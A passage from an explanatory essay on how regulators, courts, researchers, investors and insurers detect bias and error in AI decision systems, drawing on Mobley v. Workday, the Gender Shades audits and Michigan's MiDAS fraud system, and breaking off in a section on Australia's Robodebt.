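# External oversight for detecting bias and error in AI systems

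## What counts as bias and error, and why opaque systems hide them

External oversight of an AI system means checking from outside whether its results are biased or wrong. Regulators, auditors, consumer groups, journalists, researchers, courts and investors do some of this work. Companies and public authorities use AI to screen job applicants, price goods, grant credit and flag fraud, and the people affected usually cannot see how the system reached its results. The vendor is the company that builds and sells the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it to make or inform decisions. An outside body is any person or organisation that examines the system but did not build it and does not sell it or use it to make decisions.

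Suppose a woman applies for a customer service job through an employer's website and sees only the result, "not recommended". She knows her own qualifications, but not who else applied, how the software assessed her CV, or whether a person read it. The employer (the deployer) can see its own applicants' CVs and recommendations, but it usually cannot see how the vendor's model arrived at a score or how the model treats applicants at other firms. The vendor knows how it built the model and may be able to compare scores across hundreds of customers, but it may well not know the applicants' age or race. It also does not learn whether rejected applicants could have done the work, and in most cases nobody does, because the employer did not hire them.

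A lawsuit in California gives a real example of her position. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, sued the software vendor Workday in February 2023, according to the case history in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out his allegations. From 2017 he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's platform and was rejected every time. One of the jobs matched the contract work he was already doing for the same company. He sent another application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection by 1:50 a.m. The timing suggests that no person read the application, but it doesn't show why he was rejected.

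### Error and bias

An error is a result that differs from the ground truth, the correct answer for that case. Establishing the correct answer is a separate problem. A disparity is a measured difference between groups in outcomes or error rates, whatever its cause and whether or not it is lawful. Bias here means a systematic disparity, one that results from how the system works and would recur in the next batch of cases, rather than a one-time difference due to chance.

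A system can have either fault without the other. In the table, three invented systems each screen 100 men and 100 women against a standard the employer chose.

| System | Group | Meet the standard | Recommended | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Men | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| A | Women | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| B | Men | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| B | Women | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| C | Men | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| C | Women | 50 | 30 | 24 |

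System A performs poorly. In each group, it recommends ten people who don't meet the standard and passes over ten who do, so 40 of the 200 applicants get the wrong answer. But its results are the same for men and women, so someone who checked only for a gap between groups would approve it.

System B makes no errors and recommends men at twice the rate of women. Its standard might be five years of unbroken employment, which fewer women meet because more of them have taken time out to look after children. The software applies that standard perfectly, so someone who checked only its accuracy would pass it. Any fault lies in the standard, and "no errors" means only that the recommendations match it. If the ground truth were instead whether a candidate would do the job well, the same recommendations could contain many mistakes, most of them against women.

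System C shows both bias and error. It passes over 22 women and five men who meet the standard, and it recommends two women and five men who do not.

The *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024), issued by the Department of Justice and other US agencies, attributes such gaps to data that under-represents some groups or carries past prejudice forward, and to developers who misjudge who will use a system and for what. It also lists opacity as a source, which seems slightly off, since opacity hides skewed results rather than causing them.

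### A disparity is not yet unlawful discrimination

The table does not settle whether system B breaks the law. In the United States, that depends on the rule of disparate impact. The law firm Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* explains that under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on job discrimination, liability can arise when a neutral employment practice disproportionately harms a protected class. Another firm's note, Parsons Behle's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026), gives the example of a rule requiring employees to be able to lift 100 pounds. The rule may exclude many more women than men, and it is legal only if business necessity justifies it. A removals firm could probably defend the rule and a call centre could not, even if the disparity were the same at both.

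A disparate-impact claim does not require proof of intent. In Mobley's case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained that a plaintiff must show a significant disparity, identify the practice at issue and show that the practice caused the disparity. Judge Rita Lin let those claims proceed but dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, because he had alleged nothing to suggest that Workday wanted the outcome, and merely knowing that a tool disadvantages one group more than others does not amount to intent.

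Federal agencies have since backed away from disparate impact. A 2025 executive order led the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces job discrimination law, to drop the theory, as Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) recounts. The Federal Trade Commission followed, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the EEOC's reading of Title VII unconstitutional. That opinion binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that private claims and claims under state law survive it. These changes don't affect the size of a gap that an outside body measures in a hiring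 tool, but fewer federal agencies will act on it, which is a good reason to keep the measurement separate from the legal conclusion.

### Three sources of opacity

A system is opaque when the people it affects cannot see the reasons for its results. Secrecy is the most familiar cause. In Mobley's case, applicants cannot tell even whether AI was involved, because each of Workday's customers decides whether to switch on the AI features. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Tentative Ruling* (2025) proposed a laborious way to find out. Because Workday did not want to disclose its customer list, Judge Lin proposed that each applicant type in the name of every employer they had applied to through Workday since September 2020. A third-party administrator would check those names against a confidential list of employers that had enabled the features. For the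 applicants who then joined the case, the parties would ask the employers whether the software had recommended them. Outside litigation there is no such procedure, and people may not even suspect that they need one. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that people often do not know that AI is affecting them.

Vendors can also keep secrets from deployers. At a hearing, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California asked Workday's lawyer to imagine a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, to employers who don't know it does this. The lawyer accepted that an employer could be sued for intentional discrimination only if it knew. The judge observed that nobody would appear to be liable unless the law could also reach the vendor. She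 held that it could, because a vendor that takes over an employer's job of rejecting candidates may count as the employer's agent. The Joint Committee on Human Rights sees a similar mismatch in Britain, where developers are free to pass liability to deployers, who are often in a worse position to spot the risk.

Technical complexity is the second source of opacity, and disclosure does not remove it. *How the machine thinks* distinguishes deliberate secrecy from two other kinds of opacity, one caused by readers' lack of technical skill and the other by machine learning itself and the scale at which it runs. A machine-learning model finds patterns in past data, so there may be no written rule to read. The Department of Justice and its fellow agencies accepted that the workings of some systems are unclear even to their developers. Bias in such a model can be hard to detect, because the software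 may have no field for race or age and still pick up both from other details. Mobley's CV, for example, showed a degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college for men, and a graduation date of 1995.

The third source is that each person sees only one result, and it would remain even if the vendor published everything and the model were simple. System C, for example, recommends 50 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women. A woman it turns down gets the same result as 70 of every 100 women and 50 of every 100 men, so she can't tell from her refusal alone whether the system is biased or fair.

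Comparing results with a few others does not help much. Suppose ten men and ten women pool their results and find that five of the men and three of the women got through. A system that recommended everyone at the same 40% rate would produce a gap at least that large in the men's favour about one time in four, by luck alone. With 100 of each, a gap of at least 20 percentage points in the men's favour would occur by luck roughly once in 400 times. With 1,000 of each, luck is no longer a serious explanation. Bias therefore usually shows only across many cases, and measures of it, such as the impact ratio (one group's success rate divided by that of the most successful group), need records on many people.

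Courts have taken a similar view. In its order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited an earlier ruling that refused to infer a disparity "from a single data point", one man's dismissal. Mobley's first complaint failed in January 2024 partly because, as the law firm Proskauer (2024) reported, his experience alone was not enough to show a broad disparity. The court let his amended complaint proceed six months later. It described over 100 rejections across many industries, all involving Workday, and Judge Lin compared this to 100 similar applicants all being rejected by one employer.

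That was enough at a stage where the judge had to take his allegations as true, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. If a qualified applicant gets past the first screen 5% of the time, 100 straight refusals would happen by chance about 0.6% of the time. If the figure is 2%, they would happen about 13% of the time, and nobody outside knows which figure is nearer. The applications were also not independent, because the same man submitted them all with much the same history. A long run of refusals may show that something in his file leads the software to reject him, but it cannot show whether the cause is his age, his college, his test answers or an oddity in his CV's layout. To find that out, someone has to compare him with other people.

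By late 2026, the case had still not produced that comparison for age. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim when Workday asked the court in November to break up the group. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of them, that employers made the decisions, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the case data does not include it. It also says that the plaintiffs describe the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. These are one side's arguments, and Judge Lin will not hear them until 9 March 2027. The similarity between the two groups of employers shows less than it seems to, since people who join a lawsuit about rejection will mostly have been rejected everywhere. Comparing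 the success rates of all applicants, by age, with the features on and off would settle the matter. The missing age data is harder to get around, because without it a vendor can hold records on millions of people and be unable to see a disparity in them.

### Who does the examining

Three groups can examine a company's AI system: its own staff, examiners it hires, and independent examiners who act without being asked. The company's own staff have the best access but the least freedom. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites Google, which dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models. Hired examiners get the access their contract gives them, and the client may control what becomes public. Independent examiners answer to neither the vendor nor the deployer, but they often start with no access. Both hired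 and independent examiners count as outside bodies here.

Papers label these arrangements inconsistently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls an examiner hired by the company "external" and reserves "third-party" for regulators, journalists and non-profits that the company did not hire. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls the hired examiner "second-party". Raji and colleagues use "third-party" for an ostensibly independent body engaged to do an audit (a structured examination against stated criteria, ending in a report). Their example is Business for Social Responsibility, a non-profit that Facebook engaged to assess the human rights effects of its entry into Myanmar. Under the other two papers' definitions, that non-profit would be "external" or "second-party" because Facebook hired it. Asking who chose the examiner, who paid, and who could stop publication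 is safer than relying on the label.

Independence is also a matter of degree. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which deals with audits of the leading AI developers, calls for disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies shopping for a friendly auditor, and a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry in either direction. But independence is not enough by itself. Raji and colleagues recount that a US government standards institute tested commercial face recognition systems for years without breaking down the results by demographic group, although it had the independence and access to do so. It started only after the Algorithmic Justice League, an outside campaign group, published an audit that included this breakdown. The institute's figures then showed that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people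 than white people.

Each step in external oversight depends on the one before. An outside body first notices a sign that something may be wrong, such as a refusal issued at 1:50 a.m. It then gets access to either the system or records of the system's decisions. If it has access to the system, it can run test cases and check the outputs. With enough results from tests or records, it can measure how outcomes and errors differ between groups. It then reports its findings in enough detail for the vendor to respond and for someone else to repeat the work.

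## Whether customers, competitors and investors will catch the fault

External oversight takes money and skill, and much of it would be unnecessary if the market already caught faulty systems. A vendor whose product is biased or inaccurate may lose customers to a rival, see its share price fall or pay more for insurance. Market discipline is this kind of pressure from customers, competitors, investors and insurers, without the involvement of a public authority.

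### The case for relying on the market

*How Policymakers Can Foster Algorithmic Accountability* (New and Castro, 2018), a paper from the Center for Data Innovation, a US think tank, argues that a flawed system usually hurts the organisation that uses it. A bank misses out on interest payments when its model refuses a good borrower, and loses the loan when the model accepts a bad one, so it wants accurate decisions even without a regulator watching. If a dating app keeps arranging bad dates, its users leave. New and Castro are especially confident about hiring. If a company learned that its screening software was racially biased and shared the information, "no other company would buy that software", because the product would be provably inaccurate and buyers would fear a backlash.

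The economist Gary Becker made a more general version of the argument in 1957. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Competition and Discrimination* (1999) sets out the steps. An employer who dislikes employing women hires fewer of them than would maximise profit, and hires equally skilled men at higher pay instead. A rival without the prejudice hires the women and has lower costs. In a perfectly competitive market, prejudiced employers eventually go out of business, and the pay gap narrows as they do. Becker accepted that prejudiced employers can survive where companies face little competition.

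There is decent evidence that competition reduces discrimination. US states deregulated their banks between the mid-1970s and the mid-1990s, which made it easier to start new companies in other industries. *Racial Discrimination and Competition* finds that these reforms reduced the part of the Black–white wage gap that workers' characteristics do not explain. In states with relatively high racial prejudice, about a quarter of this unexplained gap disappeared after five years.

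*Market Competition and Discrimination* describes a field experiment in Bangladesh. Researchers randomly labelled rice samples with the names of farmers from the ethnic majority or a minority, and professional rice buyers judged them. The buyers rated the quality of the rice equally for both groups, but local buyers, who had market power over nearby farmers, were willing to pay less for samples with minority names.

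Lending is closer to the systems at issue, and the results are more mixed. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, a 2019 working paper by Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, estimated that discrimination led to the rejection of at least 740,000 minority mortgage applications across the market between 2009 and 2015, but found that online "fintech" lenders did not discriminate in approvals. It suggested that algorithmic lending might have increased competition or made it easier for borrowers to shop around.

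The findings on interest rates look worse. In the journal version, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) report that Black and Latino borrowers paid higher rates than white borrowers who posed the same credit risk, which cost them over $450 million a year in total. The gap at fintech lenders was similar to the gap at other lenders on mortgages backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and smaller on some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration.

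New and Castro's bank example may explain part of the difference between loan approvals and interest rates. Refusing a good borrower costs the lender money. But the lender profits from charging her more than a competitor would if she doesn't shop around, and a model that accurately predicts who won't shop around makes this easier. The incentive to be accurate therefore protects people better from wrongful refusal than from high prices.

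Butler, Mayer and Weston's *Racial Disparities in the Auto Loan Market* found that Black and Hispanic applicants' approval rates for car loans were 1.5 percentage points lower after controlling for creditworthiness, an estimated 80,000 lost loans a year. Minority borrowers also paid interest rates 0.7 percentage points higher, or $140 a year on a $20,000 debt, although they defaulted less than comparable borrowers. The results were stronger where lenders faced less competition, as Becker would expect. However, a federal anti-discrimination enforcement policy that ran from 2013 to 2018 reduced the unexplained gap in interest rates by 60%. Lenders were evidently able to make this reduction, but competition had not led them to do so.

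Competition seems to reduce discrimination, but slowly and only in part. Even in the states where bank deregulation helped most, about three-quarters of the unexplained wage gap remained after five years. Becker's argument is also difficult to apply to software, because it assumes an employer who is prejudiced and loses money as a result, while an employer with biased software may have no prejudice and not know it is losing money. That employer could still lose out to rivals who hire better people, but only if the rivals use different software. When many employers buy from one vendor, its models can reject the same applicant repeatedly.

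### Seeing the fault and tracing it to the system

Market discipline works only if the affected person can see the fault, trace it to the system and take their business elsewhere, and if the loss falls on the company that could fix it.

A dating app meets the first condition, since its users know when a date went badly. Hiring software and online pricing often do not, because a job applicant may see only a single refusal and a shopper only one price. For this reason, testers of online grocery prices had many people look up the same goods at once. New and Castro describe a job site whose advertising algorithm ignores race but uses postcodes, and so shows better jobs to one group. They accept that the public, regulators and even the site might not notice, and that without public outrage the site has no strong profit motive to look.

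An employer who buys screening software is in a better position than an applicant to catch a fault in it, but perhaps not by much. Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, interviewed researchers who had studied 4 million applications screened by the vendor pymetrics, which scores candidates on short computer games. One of them, Sarah Bana, had the impression that companies often don't fully know how their screening filters affect the pool of applicants. The vendor had published audits showing no measurable bias, and Bana thinks buyers tend to take such findings at face value. But when the researchers looked at each position separately, they found adverse results for many Black and Asian applicants.

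This is a problem for the claim that nobody would buy software known to be biased. The claim may well be true, but it assumes that a company has learned of the bias and told others. The pymetrics customers had been given a reason to believe the software was unbiased. An employer that did find bias would have a good reason to keep quiet, since rejected applicants who wanted to sue could use an announcement as evidence.

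A fault is also hard to trace when the only symptom is disappointing staff. An employer whose recruits perform badly could blame the job advert, the pay, the managers or the software, and would need a comparison to tell which was responsible.

### The applicant is not the customer

Even if an applicant could prove that the software was biased, she couldn't take her business away from the vendor, because the employer is the customer. The employer pays for a shorter list of candidates. If the software wrongly rejects 50 good applicants out of 1,000 and the employer still hires someone competent, the employer got what it wanted. It may even prefer this product to a fairer one that leaves more people to interview.

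A rejected applicant can apply elsewhere, but this puts little pressure on the employer or its vendor. The employer has already turned her away, so it doesn't mind losing her, and the next employer may use the same vendor. Derek Mobley alleges that he was rejected by multiple employers that used Workday.

A person usually cannot take a benefit claim or a parole hearing to a competing public agency. New and Castro concede this point. They note that a biased parole system harms the people it wrongly keeps in prison but does the courts little harm, so in such cases they would consider specific rules, such as making the software's code public. Their disagreement with people who want more regulation is therefore mostly about private companies, and about how often those companies suffer from their own mistakes.

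### What a company never learns about the people it rejected

A wrong decision can cost a company money without the company ever finding out. When a bank lends to someone who doesn't repay, the loss appears in its accounts, and the bank will correct this kind of mistake over time. When it refuses someone who would have repaid, there is no loan to record, so it may never correct the mistake. If it retrains its model on the loans it made, the new data will also leave out the people it refused.

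Suppose an employer's software passes 200 of 1,000 applicants to interview, and 120 of those do well. The employer knows that 60% of the recommended candidates were good, but its records would be the same whether 40 or 400 of the other 800 would have done well. A high success rate among recommended candidates is therefore almost no evidence about the applicants the software screened out.

To fix this, Bana advises employers to regularly let a random subset of applicants through the first stage and see how they fare. Suppose this employer interviews a random 50 of the 800 rejected applicants and finds that 25 do well. About half of the rejected group, or 400 people, would then have been worth interviewing. The estimate is rough, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 290 to 510, but it is clearly not 40. Getting this estimate takes only 50 extra interviews. To learn whether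 the software screens out one group's good candidates more often than another's, the employer would need a larger sample and a record of each person's group.

An employer that does this meets New and Castro's condition of learning about the fault, but one that doesn't can keep losing good staff for years.

### When leaving the fault alone is cheaper

The fourth condition concerns money, and it can fail even when a fault is worth fixing. Suppose a pricing fault costs 10,000 people $50 each, or $500,000 in total, and fixing it would cost the company $200,000. The fix is well worth making if everyone's interests count. But if there is a 5% chance that someone catches the company and makes it refund all of the money, the expected cost of doing nothing is $25,000. On average, the company saves $175,000 by leaving the fault in place.

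The customers have little reason to act either. Each has lost $50, which would not pay for an hour of a lawyer's time, and most don't know they lost it.

The result depends on the numbers, and a defender of market discipline could fairly dispute some of them, since a company that is caught may lose customers as well as pay refunds. At a 5% chance of detection, the fix pays for itself only if being caught costs the company $4 million, which is $3.5 million more than the refunds. A large consumer brand could quite possibly lose that much. A vendor that the public has never heard of is much less likely to, and a government agency has no sales to lose.

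The chance of detection matters just as much. If it rises from 5% to 40%, the expected refund equals the cost of the fix, even if the law and the penalty stay the same. Outside bodies can directly raise the chance that someone finds the fault.

The example also treats the company as a single business. With AI systems, the vendor can often fix the fault, but the deployer deals with the people harmed. If the deployer has to pay the refunds under the contract, the vendor's expected cost is close to zero, apart from any sales it loses.

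### Gender Shades and the companies it did not name

Face analysis provided a partial test of the prediction that buyers would abandon a product with a known bias. In *Gender Shades* (2018), the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ that classify faces as male or female, using 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The highest error rate among the three programs was 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

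*Actionable Auditing* (2019), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, repeated the test later that year and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The three companies named in the first study had all released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group.

Publication seems to have prompted the companies it named to act. It is harder to say that it led customers to put pressure on vendors. Amazon and Kairos sold the same kind of product and could also read the first study. If customers had started to compare vendors on the errors it reported, both companies would have had a strong reason to check their own software. More likely, IBM, Microsoft and Face++ reacted to being named.

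Five companies is a small sample, though, and the named ones may already have been working on improvements. The first test did not include Amazon and Kairos, so their error rates might have been falling too. The second test also used the same photographs, and a program can improve on a known set of pictures without improving as much on others.

Later tests covered face recognition, the related task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. In December 2019, the US government's standards institute published a demographic breakdown of results for nearly 200 algorithms. Some had very large gaps between groups, but some of the most accurate had no detectable gap in false matches. Developers could evidently avoid the problem, but almost two years after *Gender Shades* many still had not. Not all of the algorithms were products on sale, so the results are better evidence about developers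 than about buyers.

Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that gathering and disclosing information can create market pressure, and that well-publicised audits have occasionally led companies to change their models, but that neither result is guaranteed.

### Shareholder votes and private engagement

Investors own the company and can ask it questions that a customer cannot. In the United States, a shareholder who meets certain conditions can place a proposal on the ballot for the annual meeting. Most of these proposals are advisory, so the company would not have to act even if a majority voted in favor.

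Support for proposals about AI has fallen. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), by a firm that advises investors on how to vote, gives the average at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta as 21.4% in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. The number of proposals reached double digits for the first time in 2026. These are some of that year's results:

| Company | What the proposal asked for | Votes in favour |
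|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A report on how AI and data centres affect its emissions targets | 18.4% |
| Alphabet | An assessment of the risks of misusing outside data in AI | 12.3% |
| Meta | The same assessment | 10.2% |
| Alphabet | Formal responsibility for AI oversight for the board's audit committee | 3.7% |
| Amazon | An AI advisory council focused on workers | 0.001% |

The figures for Alphabet and Meta understate outside investors' support for the data proposal. The founders hold special shares that gave them 52.9% of the votes at Alphabet and 60.8% at Meta. If they voted against the proposal, at least a quarter of the other votes at each company were in favour, though it would still have clearly lost among those votes.

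Every request in the table is for a report or a change in oversight, and none of the votes revealed a biased or inaccurate system. The supporting statement for a proposal at UnitedHealth Group, a large US health insurer, mentioned possible bias in coverage decisions. PRI's *AI Governance at UnitedHealth Group Incorporated*, an entry in an investor network's database, records that this proposal also requested a public report, covering how the company uses AI and how its board oversees that use. Such a report can disclose what the company already knows, but the company will have no findings to disclose if it has never compared its decisions across groups.

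Companies can also keep shareholder proposals off the ballot. Westcott (2026) reports in *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* that Amazon left out seven of the 13 proposals due for a vote in 2026, including one on responsible AI. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, had largely stopped reviewing decisions to omit proposals in November 2025. Before that change, SEC staff had agreed to only five of Amazon's 12 requests to omit proposals in 2025, according to Glass Lewis. The SOC Investment Group, a union coalition, organised a protest vote against directors over the 2026 omissions, but the directors kept between 90% and 94% support.

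Some investors have moved to private talks instead. Westcott counts 32% fewer environmental and social proposals in 2026 than in 2025, and reports that the campaign group As You Sow sees a shift from proposals to private engagement. The Canadian investor organisation SHARE lists safeguards against algorithmic bias among the subjects it raises with companies. A large shareholder may get a franker answer in a meeting than in a published report, and the company might then fix a fault. But the people affected would not hear about the fault, and neither would other companies using the same system.

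### Lawsuits by investors

Investors can also sue when a company's statements misled them and the share price then fell. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026), a half-yearly count of such suits, reports 15 filings concerning AI in the first half of 2026, against 16 in all of 2025. Those 15 made up 13% of the main category of filings but 73% of the investor losses, or $385 billion. Cornerstone measures these losses by the fall in a company's market value at the end of the period covered by the suit.

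Few of these cases involve biased decisions. Only two of the 15 were solely about a company's use of AI, while most concerned AI development, data centres or hardware. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings Remain Steady While Size of Filings Increased Substantially* (2025) describes one common type, "AI washing", in which a company exaggerates what its AI can do. Biased decisions seldom lead to these suits because investors need a large fall in the share price to bring one, and the $500,000 of harm in the pricing example would not cause such a fall at a big company.

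One case did concern whether a product worked. Evolv Technologies sells AI weapon scanners to schools, stadiums and music venues. 404 Media's *Shareholders Sue Evolv AI Weapon Detecting Company* reports that shareholders accused the company of exaggerating how well the scanners detect weapons. By then the press had published critical coverage, and the SEC and the Federal Trade Commission were investigating.

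The FTC later settled with Evolv over the company's claims about detection, false alarms and test results. Hunterbrook's *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* notes that the agency's complaint mirrored the findings of earlier investigations, including those of IPVM, a research group that covers the security industry. Outside researchers and reporters had raised the problem before the shareholders acted.

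The investors' case ended in a $15 million settlement, which was agreed in principle in August 2025 and submitted to the court for approval in April 2026. The settlement also covers claims about how the company booked revenue, according to Law360's *In re Evolv Technologies Holdings Inc. Securities Litigation*. Bloomberg Law's *Security Tech Firm Evolv Settles Investor Claims for $15 Million* (2026) puts it at about 9% of the estimated maximum damages, which implies a maximum of roughly $167 million. The money goes to shareholders, not to schools that bought scanners. Hunterbrook's headline indicates that schools kept using the scanners after the FTC acted, so public evidence of a problem did not necessarily make customers leave.

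### Insurers

In principle, insurers could be good overseers. An insurer that will have to pay for a company's mistakes can ask for test results before it offers cover, and charge more if there aren't any. It also sees claims from many companies, so it may notice a faulty product before any one customer does.

Some insurers are preparing to leave the risk out of their policies instead. Verisk, whose standard wording many US insurers use, has written three optional exclusions for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* gives January 2026 as their starting date. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in July that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them, but neither Verisk's expert nor Alana McMullin, a lawyer in the field, could say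 how many would. McMullin expected insurers to adopt some form of AI exclusion quickly, but thought some might cover AI risks for an extra premium, and those are the insurers with a reason to inspect the systems.

The three exclusions matter less for biased decisions than the attention to them suggests. Independent Agent distinguishes generative AI from AI that processes data and makes decisions, so a model that only scores loan applications would seem to fall outside the exclusions. They also apply to general liability policies, which cover harms such as bodily injury and property damage, and a refused job or loan normally counts as neither. The insurer Berkley has a broader exclusion that applies to any use or development of AI and is meant for policies that protect directors and professional firms against claims over their decisions.

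An exclusion shows that an insurer considers a type of risk hard to price. It does not show that any particular system is faulty, and an insurer that has excluded AI no longer needs to find out. The exclusion also means that the company must bear any loss itself. In the pricing example, if an insurer would have paid the whole $500,000 refund, the company's expected cost of doing nothing was zero, apart from its premiums. With the exclusion, that expected cost is $25,000 again, which is still less than the $200,000 cost of the fix.

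## Picking up the first signs: complaints, appeals and incident reports

When the market misses a fault, the first sign usually comes from the people it has hurt, who can spot some mistakes much more easily than others. A woman told to repay benefits for weeks when she had no job knows the demand is wrong, but a rejected job applicant doesn't know whether a better system would have chosen her. Three well-known failures of government systems, in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands, all involved wrongful demands for money. That is probably one reason they came to light, and a similar fault in hiring or pricing could last much longer.

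An outside body has five main sources of early signs, and each gives a skewed picture.

| Signal | Who holds it | What it over-represents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Deployers, ombudsmen, law clinics, reporters | People who can see the mistake and have time to argue; faults already in the news | People who don't know a system was involved, or who gained from its mistake |
| Overturned appeals | Tribunals and deployers | Strong cases and people with help | People who missed the letter or the deadline |
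| Whistleblowers | Staff, contractors and their documents | Faults that trouble someone enough to risk a job | Faults that nobody inside has looked for |
| Public statistics | Government departments | Sudden changes, including harmless ones | Steady faults, and gaps between groups that the figures don't separate |
| Incident databases | Their editors | Cases that reached the press | Cases that nobody wrote about |

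People cannot complain about a system if they don't know it was used on them, and New York City's complaint line for automated hiring tools received hardly any complaints. Complaint numbers also depend on news coverage. Metro Times' *Criminalizing the unemployed* (2015) reports that calls to a Detroit law centre about fraud accusations rose after Michigan introduced its new system, then rose much faster after a lawsuit over it. The second rise may show only that more people had heard where to call.

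### What an overturned appeal proves

An overturned appeal is stronger evidence than a complaint, because a judge or tribunal has looked at the case. Suppose a benefits office refuses 50,000 claims, 1,000 people appeal, and the tribunal overturns 800 of the refusals. Then at least 800 of the 50,000 refusals, or 1.6%, were wrong.

The 80% figure may not hold for all the refusals, because the people who appealed are not a random sample and probably had better cases than most. The other 49,000 refusals could all be right or all be wrong, so based on the appeals alone, the overall error rate could be anywhere from 1.6% to 99.6%. If 5% of those 49,000 were wrong, the overall rate would be 6.5%.

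People who don't complain or appeal haven't necessarily accepted the decision. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* describes how Michigan sent fraud decisions to out-of-date addresses and treated them as final if nobody appealed within 30 days.

Even the 1.6% figure is based on the assumption that the office decided those 800 cases wrongly given the information it had. Appeals often bring out new facts, and some of the 800 may have succeeded only because the claimant found a missing payslip.

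### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's figures show how far appeals can mislead, because the state later reviewed the decisions that nobody had appealed. In October 2013 its Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, a $47 million system that looked for discrepancies in benefit claims and could issue a fraud finding without human review. The agency then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount.

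Metro Times followed one claimant, whom it called Sue, to her hearing. She had started a job on 14 February 2014. According to her lawyer, David Blanchard, the system spread her pay for January to March equally over 13 weeks, so she seemed to have earned wages before the job began. The state sought more than $11,000 from her. Blanchard showed the judge a spreadsheet of the calculation, and the judge dismissed the fraud claim.

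Judges who heard appeals involving Michigan's unemployment agency were among the first to raise the alarm, according to the Detroit Free Press' *Judges feel pressured after blasting Michigan jobless agency*. Agency managers complained to a senior official about the judges, and the official pressured them.

Steve Gray, the professor who directed a free law clinic at the University of Michigan, also saw a large increase in fraud accusations from 2013 and realised that most of the accused people he met were innocent. FOX 17's *Unemployment fraud investigation* (2015) reports that Luke Schaefer, a professor of social work, checked the public figures and found 27,000 fraud cases in 2014, five times as many as in a typical year, and that he and Gray told the US Department of Labor in late May 2015. The department oversees the state agency, so it was well placed to treat the cases as a pattern.

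The appeals made it unlikely that the jump came from a new system catching more real fraud. Michigan's Auditor General found that judges had upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016). The agency had meanwhile blamed employers for supplying inaccurate information, and its spokesman told WDET that "there's nothing wrong with the system" (*Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases*). In September 2015, almost two years after the launch, the agency stopped making purely automated fraud findings, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Michigan’s MiDAS Unemployment System*.

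Later accounts, including *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Kohl's and Carr, 2024), give MiDAS an error rate of 93%. That figure comes from a first, partial review, in which the state looked at 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 (Michigan Building Trades, 2017).

The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers the full review of 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The state reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that it had passed to an investigator, or about 70% overall. Among the findings that were appealed, 92% were not upheld, so the appeals had overstated the problem, but by much less than they could have.

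Some people still owed money after a reversal. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. This is the agency's account of its own mistakes, but it shows why it is important to check what "wrong" refers to before quoting an error rate.

### Australia's Robodebt

Australia made much the same averaging mistake on a larger scale. Robodebt, a scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits, used a simple rule and no machine learning. According to an overview by the Royal Commission that investigated it, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the government took the income that employers had reported to the tax office and, unless the person supplied better information, spread it evenly over the fortnights in the period.

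Suppose someone earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. Averaging her income over the year puts it at $1,000 a fortnight, including the 13 fortnights in which she earned nothing, so she appears to owe money for the months when she was out of work.

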